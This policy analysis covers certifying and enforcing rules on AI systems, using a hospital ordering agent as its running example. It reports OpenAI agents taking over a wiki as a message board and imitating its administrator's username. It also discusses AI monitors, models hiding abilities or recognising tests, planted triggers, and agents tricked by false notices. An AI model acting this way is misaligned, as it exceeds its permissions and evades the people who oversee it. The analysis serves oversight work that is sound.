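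All four systems could do serious harm, but each rule covers only one of them.

### Why a fixed compute line ages

Developers can estimate how much computing a training run will need before they start it, so they can tell early whether a compute threshold will apply. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) accepts such thresholds as a first screen. But neither the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations nor the 10^26 threshold in a since-revoked American executive order counts the computing a model uses after training.

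A model can solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, or if it tries many times and keeps the best answer. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons for longer or makes more attempts. The second model would fall below both thresholds.

This substitution gets cheaper every year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. At a 13-fold annual decline, performance that takes 100 attempts and $30 on a hard problem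 today would cost $2.31 after one year and 18 cents after two. A threshold that counts only training would not change as these costs fell.

The Epoch figure measures the cost of running models, not training them. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^27 operations today would therefore drop below the threshold in S. 2938 after about two years at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest.

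Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that what buyers pay fell much more slowly. Adjusted for quality, posted prices roughly halved in a year, and the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more text. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, which is a better guide to what somebody avoiding a threshold could do. The decline they found also slows, from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about 5-fold two years later. But even a cost that halves each year falls tenfold in a little over three years, and many statutes go unamended for longer than that.

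A regulator could keep lowering the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 operations, lowered 13-fold a year, would be about 6 × 10^23 after two years. A hundred of the chips in the earlier examples could exceed that in ten weeks, for about $330,000 in rent. The rule would then cover many harmless models, and *The Closing Window* warns that training would eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors.

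Developers can also build on somebody else's model, either by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) or by distilling it (training a smaller model on its answers). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the original model. Under 2025 European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computing, although far less could be enough to remove the model's safeguards.

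### Capability, purpose and permissions

Measuring a system's capabilities assesses its danger more directly. The American government's classified benchmark measures hacking ability, but the think tank IAPS notes that the executive order does not specify which factors determine whether a system is covered.

Somebody also has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. A regulator could get round this circularity by using a low compute threshold to decide which models get a short test, and the result of that test to decide which need a full one. A low threshold does less harm when crossing it leads only to a few days of tests. The retrained hacking model would still go untested unless the rule also covered people who modify models.

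Rules based on purpose don't cover the ordering agent and are hard to apply to office agents that have no fixed purpose. A rule based on permissions would cover both. For example, it might apply to any agent that can spend more than €10,000 a day, delete records or move machinery without approval. Bengio and colleagues see guidance in several countries moving this way, with more focus on what an agent can do, how independently it acts and where it operates.

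The hospital's IT staff could check such a rule without running any tests, but they would need to count the access an agent can obtain as well as the access they gave it. An agent that runs on an employee's computer may be able to open everything the employee can. Two agents with limits of €9,000 each could together exceed the threshold, even though each is under it. If the ordering agent cannot pay a supplier itself, it might also ask an accounts agent to do so.

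A rule based on permissions would miss the pathogen chatbot, which needs none to give a terrorist advice. Lawmakers will probably have to combine the rules. Compute and capability are suitable for deciding which models to check, while purpose and permissions are better for deciding which customer-installed systems to check. A check of the ordering agent could then cover its limits and its behaviour with suppliers, without repeating the pathogen tests that its model's developer has already run.

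### Harm before release

Many rules apply only from release. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January, immediately lets it write code and run experiments inside the company, and releases it on 1 June. Under Warner's floor bill, which requires access 45 days before release, the government might first see the model in mid-April, after three and a half months of internal use.

Thieves could copy the weights in that time. An agent with an employee's passwords could delete data or break into another organisation's systems, and an agent that helps with safety research could spoil the results. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations. Bengio and colleagues warn that people may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight. A flawed model in internal use could therefore weaken the tests that its successor has to pass.

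Ansari cites legal research which concludes that the EU's AI Act applies to internal systems, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how to carry out those duties in practice. This is compatible with the gaps Kwon and Casper found, since a law can apply without anyone knowing what it requires day to day.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want government evaluators to test models before internal use. Deciding when internal use begins is difficult because a model changes constantly during training and researchers try out many intermediate versions. Requiring separate approval for each version would halt research. One workable option is to start the duty when a version is first permitted to act outside a sealed test environment without a person approving each step, for instance by running code on the company's network. The developer might then have to secure the weights, restrict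 the agent's passwords and monitor it live, with the full safety case due before release.

### Published weights

An authority cannot fully withdraw an open model's certificate, because nobody can recall published weights. Hospitals and cloud companies may obey the withdrawal, but a criminal will keep using a copy. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove the controls inside a model, while controls on an outside platform can survive. However, a platform's controls don't affect somebody who runs the model at home.

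The assessor of an open model therefore has to consider the worst version that others could make of it. Bengio and colleagues want testers to deliberately retrain such models for harm before release and measure what the retrained models can do. They consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. A developer could also offer the model through its own servers for some months first, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. This would reveal mistakes while the developer could still correct them, although users who meant harm might wait for the weights.

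Open models also limit what a certificate for a closed model can achieve. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models are 3 to 12 months behind closed ones on common benchmarks. Even if an authority allows only vetted companies to use a closed model's hacking capabilities, anyone may be able to download an open model with similar capabilities within a year unless the authority also controls open releases.

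Open weights do have one advantage for certification. The hospital can keep its own copy of the exact model the assessor examined, and no supplier can suddenly replace it.

### A certificate for one version

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a certificate that covers one version of an agent within a formally defined operating envelope. The envelope has five parts, written E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩:

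| Part | For the hospital's ordering agent |
|---|---|
| Π, permissions | Read stock levels and place orders, but never edit the supplier list |
| Σ, domain | Medicines in the hospital's catalogue |
| Φ, safety properties | No order ever exceeds €5,000 |
| Γ, governance rules | The laws on buying and storing medicines |
| Λ, autonomy level | Acts alone within its limits, and asks a pharmacist when unsure |

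A run complies only if every step stays within the envelope. The four autonomy levels range from an agent that only suggests actions to one that acts alone and reports afterwards. Higher levels require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark.

Software would generate the scenarios from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts, roles and rules. An agent that passes at least 95 per cent of them would get approval. A senior person would have to review a result between 80 and 95 per cent, and the system would block deployment below 80 per cent. A digital signature would tie the certificate to the agent's code and to the versions of its model and the ontology, and a change to any of these would void the certificate.

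One of their cases shows why an assessor should look beyond the model. A Vietnamese bank tried out an agent that checked new customers against sanctions lists. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations list because a rule for converting names had dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. Nothing in the case suggests that a better language model would have helped.

The experiment tested only the software that writes the scenarios. Scenarios based on the ontology covered 48 per cent of a checklist of 125 legal requirements, compared with 33 per cent for scenarios built around imaginary users and 41 per cent for those from a plain prompt. Only the difference between the ontology and imaginary-user scenarios was statistically significant. The scheme requires 95 per cent coverage. In the main trial, the ontology's scenarios exposed 40 per cent of the faults that the researchers had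 planted in agents, no better than the other methods.

No agent in the pilot reached the 95 per cent pass mark, and the gate that would block uncertified agents still exists only as a design. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, and one person designed both the ontology and the checklist. The definition of the envelope is useful regardless of these results, but there is no evidence yet that agents certified this way cause fewer accidents.

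Tying a certificate this tightly to one version also discourages repairs. If the red team finds that the hospital's agent obeys a false recall form, the developer's repair changes the code and voids the certificate. The hospital must then choose between a certified agent with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. A rule could let developers make urgent repairs at once and send the evidence within, say, two weeks. It could also allow any change that only removes permissions, although even such a change can cause problems, since an agent that can no longer cancel orders cannot correct a duplicate.

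### Scoring one deployment

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certifying each deployment separately. The proposal describes a deployment by its model, data, possible actions, human supervision, technical controls and intended use. It scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. The regulator sets minimum scores for each country and field, and a deployment that falls below any of them fails.

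If the minimum is 70 on every dimension, the hospital's agent would fail with scores of 90, 85, 88, 92 and 60, even though they average 83. Like the weakest-link rule for sandbox evidence, the minimum prevents a developer from making up for poor records with good behaviour. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach the minimum. Two hospitals using the same agent could get different results if only one had a pharmacist on duty at night.

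The certificate has an expiry date, and the authority can suspend or revoke it after a serious incident or if the system changes beyond its approved scope. Anyone who relies on it, such as an insurer, could check its status online.

Saparning presents a specification and reports no trial. The scores are the weak point because there is no agreed way to measure an agent's effects on third parties on a 100-point scale. The direction of the risk scale is also unclear, since the proposal defines the score as the expected probability and severity of harm but requires it to exceed a minimum, which makes sense only if a higher score means less risk.

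### Changes after approval

An agent can change a lot while its model stays the same. If the hospital gives the ordering agent a tool for correcting stock records, the agent can hide a shortage instead of fixing it. A new instruction to cut costs by a tenth might lead it to let reserves run down.

Memory is harder to control because it changes without anyone installing an update. Suppose a supplier tells the agent in March that a brand of insulin is unavailable, and the agent stores this as a fact and still avoids the brand in June. Its code, model and ontology haven't changed since approval, so Tuan and Sanyal's signature would still be valid. Bengio and colleagues recommend checking new information before an agent stores it long-term, saving copies of the memory so staff can restore an earlier state, and monitoring for drift with software that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports.

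Bengio and colleagues cover both approval and later changes with one principle, which they call validated deployment. The criteria for releasing an agent should reflect its autonomy, its abilities and the sensitivity of its work, and there should also be criteria for updating and withdrawing it. The people responsible therefore revisit their approval while the agent operates. Under guidance from Amazon's cloud business, for example, an agent starts with mandatory human oversight and automatically loses autonomy after a security event. Companies that supply models should announce important changes so that customers know when to check their agents again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that established techniques for testing and deploying agents are still scarce, so the principle gives a regulator a list of decisions to make but few thresholds for making them.

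#### Two legal models for updates

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes the provider described in advance in the technical file do not count as substantial.

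In the United States, the FDA lets the maker of a medical device get changes approved in advance. Congress authorised these "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI software two years later. A plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the maker will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The maker can then update the device without a new application, provided it follows the plan, the results meet the agreed criteria and the device keeps its intended use. In its guidance, the agency favours a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify, such as retraining an image-reading program on scans from a new machine.

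Both models let a company plan ahead. Under the American model, the regulator reviews the plan before the company relies on it, while in Europe no outside party reviews it for most listed uses.

#### Replacing the hospital agent's model

Neither law covers the ordering agent, but a regulator could borrow either approach. Suppose the developer puts a new language model into version 2.3 and calls the result version 2.4.

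The agent's purpose stays the same, so under the European approach the answer depends on whether the developer had foreseen the replacement and whether it affects compliance. It might well affect compliance, since the new model could act on a false recall that the old one ignored. The developer would make this judgement itself and save money by calling the change minor. If the hospital replaced the model on its own initiative and the change was substantial, the hospital would become the provider and have to assess the agent.

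Under the American approach, the developer would have agreed on the conditions when it applied for the first certificate. They might be:

- The new model gets the same tools, permissions and spending limits as the old one.
- It completes 2,200 simulated orders without a serious mistake, and the developer reports every attempt.
- A red team tries both the old attacks and new ones.
- For the first two weeks, a pharmacist approves each order.
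- The hospital can return to version 2.3 within an hour.

If the new model made a serious mistake in the simulation, the hospital would stay on version 2.3. It can do that only while the old model is available, and companies that sell access to models regularly retire old ones. The certificate should therefore require notice before a model is retired, with a notice period longer than the tests take.

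The American approach suits the hospital better because someone other than the developer sets the conditions, but the regulator would have to approve them without having seen the new model. A medical device maker usually retrains its own program, whereas the agent's developer may know little about how its supplier trained the replacement. A plan could reasonably cover a newer model of the same kind, but a model that can also operate a computer on its own should need a fresh application.

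Certificates also need an expiry date when the agent itself never changes, because its suppliers and attackers can change. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for regulated products and four for the listed uses. For the ordering agent, the red team's findings might reasonably last a year at most, because new attacks appear so quickly. The proof that the payment system refuses orders above €5,000 could remain valid until somebody changes that system.

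Repeating the old tests may also be less informative with a new model, because it may be better at recognising them. Version 2.4 could make fewer mistakes than version 2.3 in the simulation but more on the ward. The two weeks of supervised orders therefore matter as much as the 2,200 simulated ones, and the pharmacist should compare version 2.4's orders with those version 2.3 would have placed from the same stock levels.

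## Who does the testing, and how is the requirement enforced?

The developer, an auditor or a government body could test each new version of the hospital's agent, and each of these testers has a different weakness.

| | Skill | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Usually the highest, because its staff built the system | Loses sales if the system fails | Everything |
| Paid auditor | Varies, with no agreed minimum for frontier AI | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract allows |
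| State tester | High in Britain, but many governments have few specialists | Doesn't need developers' money, but answers to ministers | By agreement, unless a law compels more |

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that a developer's staff, outside researchers and users each miss some of a complex system's risks. The staff have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often find behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

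Outside scrutiny can also improve a developer's own checks. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, Anthropic found the January break-in that its first search had missed.

### What each level of access reveals

Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss too much. The table shows what the usual levels of access would mean for the hospital's ordering agent.

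| Access | What the assessor gets | What the assessor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Inputs and outputs | The agent obeys a false recall notice that the testers thought of sending |
| Written reasoning | The text the model produces before it acts | It trusted the notice because of the letterhead |
| Some internals ("grey-box") | Probabilities, some internal activity, permission to fine-tune | A skill that the model did not show in ordinary tests |
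| Weights ("white-box") | All of the model's parameters and internal activity | A planted trigger, or internal signs that it recognises tests |
| Staff and records ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, logs, interviews | The developer threw away six failed batches of tests before submitting the seventh |

Suppose someone has trained the agent to pay any invoice that contains one particular product code out of ten million. An auditor who tries 10,000 codes at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. An auditor who has the model's weights can guide the search by calculating how small changes to the input would affect the output. This can still fail, but it is much better than guessing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that black-box results depend heavily on how the evaluator draws out a model's abilities.

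But the weights contain no record of the failed batches. An auditor needs documents and staff interviews to learn about them, so more technical access cannot replace access to the company. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders rarely get either kind of access, and developers decide how much to allow.

METR's tests of new Claude models illustrate how little testers can learn from queries alone. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities and would have needed to write harder tasks to do so. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model and its reasoning for ten business days. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, such as scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary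 before METR approved it.

Investigators often have the least access to an AI system after an accident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) observes that a regulator called in at that point typically sees only inputs and outputs, and needs the model owner's cooperation to see anything more. An organization that runs an agent on another company's model, such as a hospital, usually has the prompts and a record of each action. A law could require it to keep these logs for several years, so that investigators have some evidence that doesn't depend on the supplier.

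Developers reasonably worry that an auditor with access to a model's weights could leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or through software that lets them study the weights without copying them. Attackers also target assessors. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

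### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that as of mid-July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic breaks the argument into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm. In one section, Claude, the model family being assessed, reviews the assessment.

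Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

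A regulator who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. The reviewers' main reason for agreeing with Anthropic also gets weaker each time the company trains a more capable model.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's previous report, which argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence.

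Under drug-style approval, an inadequate report would be grounds for refusing a certificate, even if the assessor suspected the model was harmless. If officials instead had to prove danger in court, they could make almost no use of METR's reviews.

#### Six evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can remove sensitive information in categories fixed in advance. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

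The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private report and extensive other data from the company. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

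Deeper access gave METR grounds to disagree more sharply, but the public has to take much of that disagreement on trust. A state regulator could partly solve this problem by reading the unredacted version, as long as it employed people able to judge it. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Evaluators can also attack a company's safeguards instead of reading about them. Earlier in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

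### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator without enough specialists may let a manufacturer's own employees certify its products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long worked this way, and Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this approach. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high, but it relied on only one sensor at a time. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

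By November 2016, the FAA had handed 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who worked on the agency's behalf. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Boeing originally told the FAA that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but several of the FAA officials who most needed to know did not find out. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what airline pilots must learn. Because of that deception, the pilots' manuals left out MCAS.

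The same thing could happen to the hospital if an assessor approved an agent that can spend €5,000 per order and the developer later raised the limit without telling the assessor. Boeing's employees had the skill and access to notice the danger, but they worked for a company in a hurry to compete with Airbus, and the FAA didn't have the information they had.

American flying became very safe while the FAA relied on delegation, so the crashes don't prove that delegation always fails. In December 2020, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who certify on its behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who pressure them. Delegation to AI developers would start from a weaker position, because the FAA could compare the MAX with decades of similar aircraft, while AI regulators have nothing comparable.

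### Accrediting and paying auditors

The White House Accord obliges six companies to hire outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules would probably bring her business, but her objection is sound. A company could pay an auditor to approve controls that the auditor had helped design, and readers could mistake a favourable report on a narrow set of controls for an endorsement of the whole system.

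Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work. Anthropic's own criteria, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), are that evaluators should have relevant expertise and hold no shares in the company they evaluate. The update names the consulting firm Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture also has a large partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude to companies, the kind of relationship that Desai wants auditors to disclose.

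Since 2025, the international standard ISO/IEC 42006 has set accreditation requirements for firms that certify companies' procedures for managing AI. These requirements do not cover whether a firm can detect that a model is hiding its abilities, and no comparable accreditation does.

One reason, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that developers don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. For now, accreditation could show that an auditor is honest, careful and good at known methods. That would be enough for most checks on the hospital's agent, but it would not make an unreliable test for misalignment reliable.

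Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, proposes government-accredited auditors, with a regulator reviewing their reports and directly auditing the riskiest systems. He also draws on banking, where American banks designed their own stress tests until the 2008 financial crisis. Congress then had the Federal Reserve set the scenarios, which banks run through their own models. An AI regulator could similarly set the scenarios and leave developers to run them, which would at least make the results comparable.

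#### Random assignment and pooled fees

There is good evidence that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally picked and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

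The researchers made the changes together, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. A second team can also check a smoke reading more easily than a judgement about a model's hidden motives. Random assignment works only if there are enough competent auditors. It would work better for products like the hospital's agent, which dozens of firms could learn to audit, than for frontier models, which few outsiders know how to assess.

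Pooled fees avoid this problem. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their computing or revenue, and the regulator could use it to pay whichever assessor it chose. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

An evaluator can depend on a developer even without being paid by it. METR was not paid for its work on Mythos 5.1, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR discloses. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's published criticism is some evidence that its judgement is independent. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can ignore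 METR's findings and only a law could change that.

### What governments can spend on testing

METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. At $10 million a year, the American government's testing centre would take seven years to receive as much, and Britain's AISI would take nearly a year.

AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The European Commission's AI Office had about 125 employees that year, but they also handled research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. Governments therefore seem to need private assessors for now, even where they would prefer to do the testing themselves. They could reserve their own staff for the few jobs nobody else can do well, such as classified tests and rechecking auditors' work.

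Complete agents are also more expensive to test than models. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said in October that a weaker model with better surrounding software can outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes. A state tester that examines only the model may therefore underestimate what an agent built on it can do.

### Finding a system that nobody declared

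A regulator first has to learn that a system exists. People can see a driverless car, but an agent working inside a company leaves few traces outside it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August an unreleased internal model called Model 2, which it had no plans to sell. If Anthropic had not disclosed the model, a regulator would have had no obvious way to find out about it.

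Developers don't always report problems promptly. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. One agent imitated the administrator's username by using a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. OpenAI apparently knew about the incident many months before it became public in September.

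Employees are the people most likely to know about an undeclared system. California's SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers, but it doesn't pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases, and an AI regulator could do the same.

Customers can also help enforce the requirement. If the law barred hospitals from using an ordering agent without a certificate, a hospital would look up the certificate number in a public register before buying, and an uncertified agent would have few legal buyers. When a developer uses a model internally, there is no customer to check for a certificate, so regulators would need inspections or records from the data centres where the model runs.

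### Checking that the tested system is the one in use

If customers can download a model, anyone can check that it is the certified version by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one on the certificate. This is harder to check when the model runs on the developer's own servers. The regulator can inspect the servers, or buy access under another name and repeat some of the tests.

Developers have sometimes submitted a special version for testing. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a popular ranking based on users' votes. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked 32nd when it was added later. Nothing important depended on that ranking, so a developer that needs a certificate has far more reason to submit a special version.

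Even when the deployed model is the one that was tested, its safeguards may be missing. Anthropic uses filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, these filters did not run on 133 million conversations that contractors had with its models over eleven months, until April 2026. A red team testing the filtered public product would not have found this gap. A certificate should therefore list every group of users it covers, and the developer should have to show from its logs that the safeguards are running for each group.

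### The suspension of Cruise

California's treatment of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, is one of the fullest examples of a regulator enforcing a permit for an autonomous system. Cruise needed permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles licensed its cars to drive themselves, and the Public Utilities Commission licensed it to carry passengers. In August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

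On the night of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them a video of the crash. The DMV says the video ended before the car dragged the woman, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had played the full recording. The DMV received the complete video on 13 October.

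On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and driverless service with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a person at the wheel. The same day, the utilities commission suspended the permit it had issued, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country.

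In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. In December, it dismissed nine senior managers and about a quarter of its workforce. A law firm that Cruise had hired reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. It found no proof of a plan to mislead regulators, and said a bad internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings.

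The fines came later:

| Date | Authority | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Federal road safety agency | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | A false report meant to influence an investigation | $500,000 |

Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, so the $2.1 million in fines equaled less than seven hours of its losses. The suspension of its driverless permits did far more damage. Cruise never got them back, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

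The DMV could act quickly, without going to court first, because Cruise needed its permission to operate. But the DMV took 22 days to act, and driverless Cruise cars continued to carry passengers for most of that time. The DMV also depended on another agency for a crucial fact. A rule requiring recordings of every serious crash to be sent straight to the regulator would have prevented the dispute over what Cruise had shown.

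Officials may hesitate to suspend a system that too many people depend on. Passengers can still take taxis and buses if a robotaxi service is suspended, but suspending the hospital's agent could leave wards short of medicine if the pharmacists no longer order by hand. Before a hospital deploys such an agent, the regulator should therefore require the hospital to show that it can manage without the agent for several weeks.

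### Fines and the gain from early release

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the company has to pay, F is the fine and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and a new model would earn it an extra $10 million a day. It would gain $450 million by skipping a 45-day review.

The maximum fine of $1 million for a violation of SB 53 equals about two and a half hours of that gain. Even the minimum fine in S. 2938, $1 million a day, would offset only a tenth of it. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer, the maximum would be $600 million, which would deter it only if the chance of paying the fine were above 75 per cent. At a 50 per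 cent chance, the fine would have to exceed $900 million.

The calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which may matter more to it than the fine. It also leaves out customers who sign long contracts with whoever releases first, which makes the gain larger. A suspension has the advantage of costing the developer more when the model is more successful. If the regulator took this model off the market for 45 days, the developer would lose the whole $450 million without anyone having to calculate it, and an additional fine would make the violation unprofitable.

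False statements need heavier penalties than late paperwork, because every other check relies on what developers report. Boeing and Cruise accepted criminal charges of misleading the federal government under agreements that let them avoid trial if they complied with the terms. Individual managers may worry more about prosecution than their employers do, though a jury acquitted the only Boeing pilot to stand trial over the 737 MAX.

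Enforcement of the AI Act has barely begun. As of December 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, and most duties on high-risk systems do not apply for another year. The Commission is also likely to be slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it imposed its first fine in December 2025, on X, two years after opening the case. At that pace, the first fine for a general-purpose model would come in the second half of 2028, when the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

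### Providers abroad

The AI Act also applies to companies based outside the EU that sell AI systems within it, and they must generally appoint a representative there. Fines can be hard to collect from a company with no European office. Privacy regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, more than €95 million in total. Clearview maintained that European privacy law did not apply to it, and the regulators have struggled to collect.

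Regulators can act faster by blocking access. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what it did with personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy. Its app disappeared from the Italian app stores, and the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's published weights and run the model at home.

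Regulators therefore have more power over foreign systems when they can act through companies in their own country, such as app stores, cloud providers and the businesses that buy the systems. If the hospital's agent came from a developer with no local office, the health authority could forbid the hospital to use it without a certificate. The developer would then have to have the agent tested to make the sale, even if no court could make the developer pay a fine.
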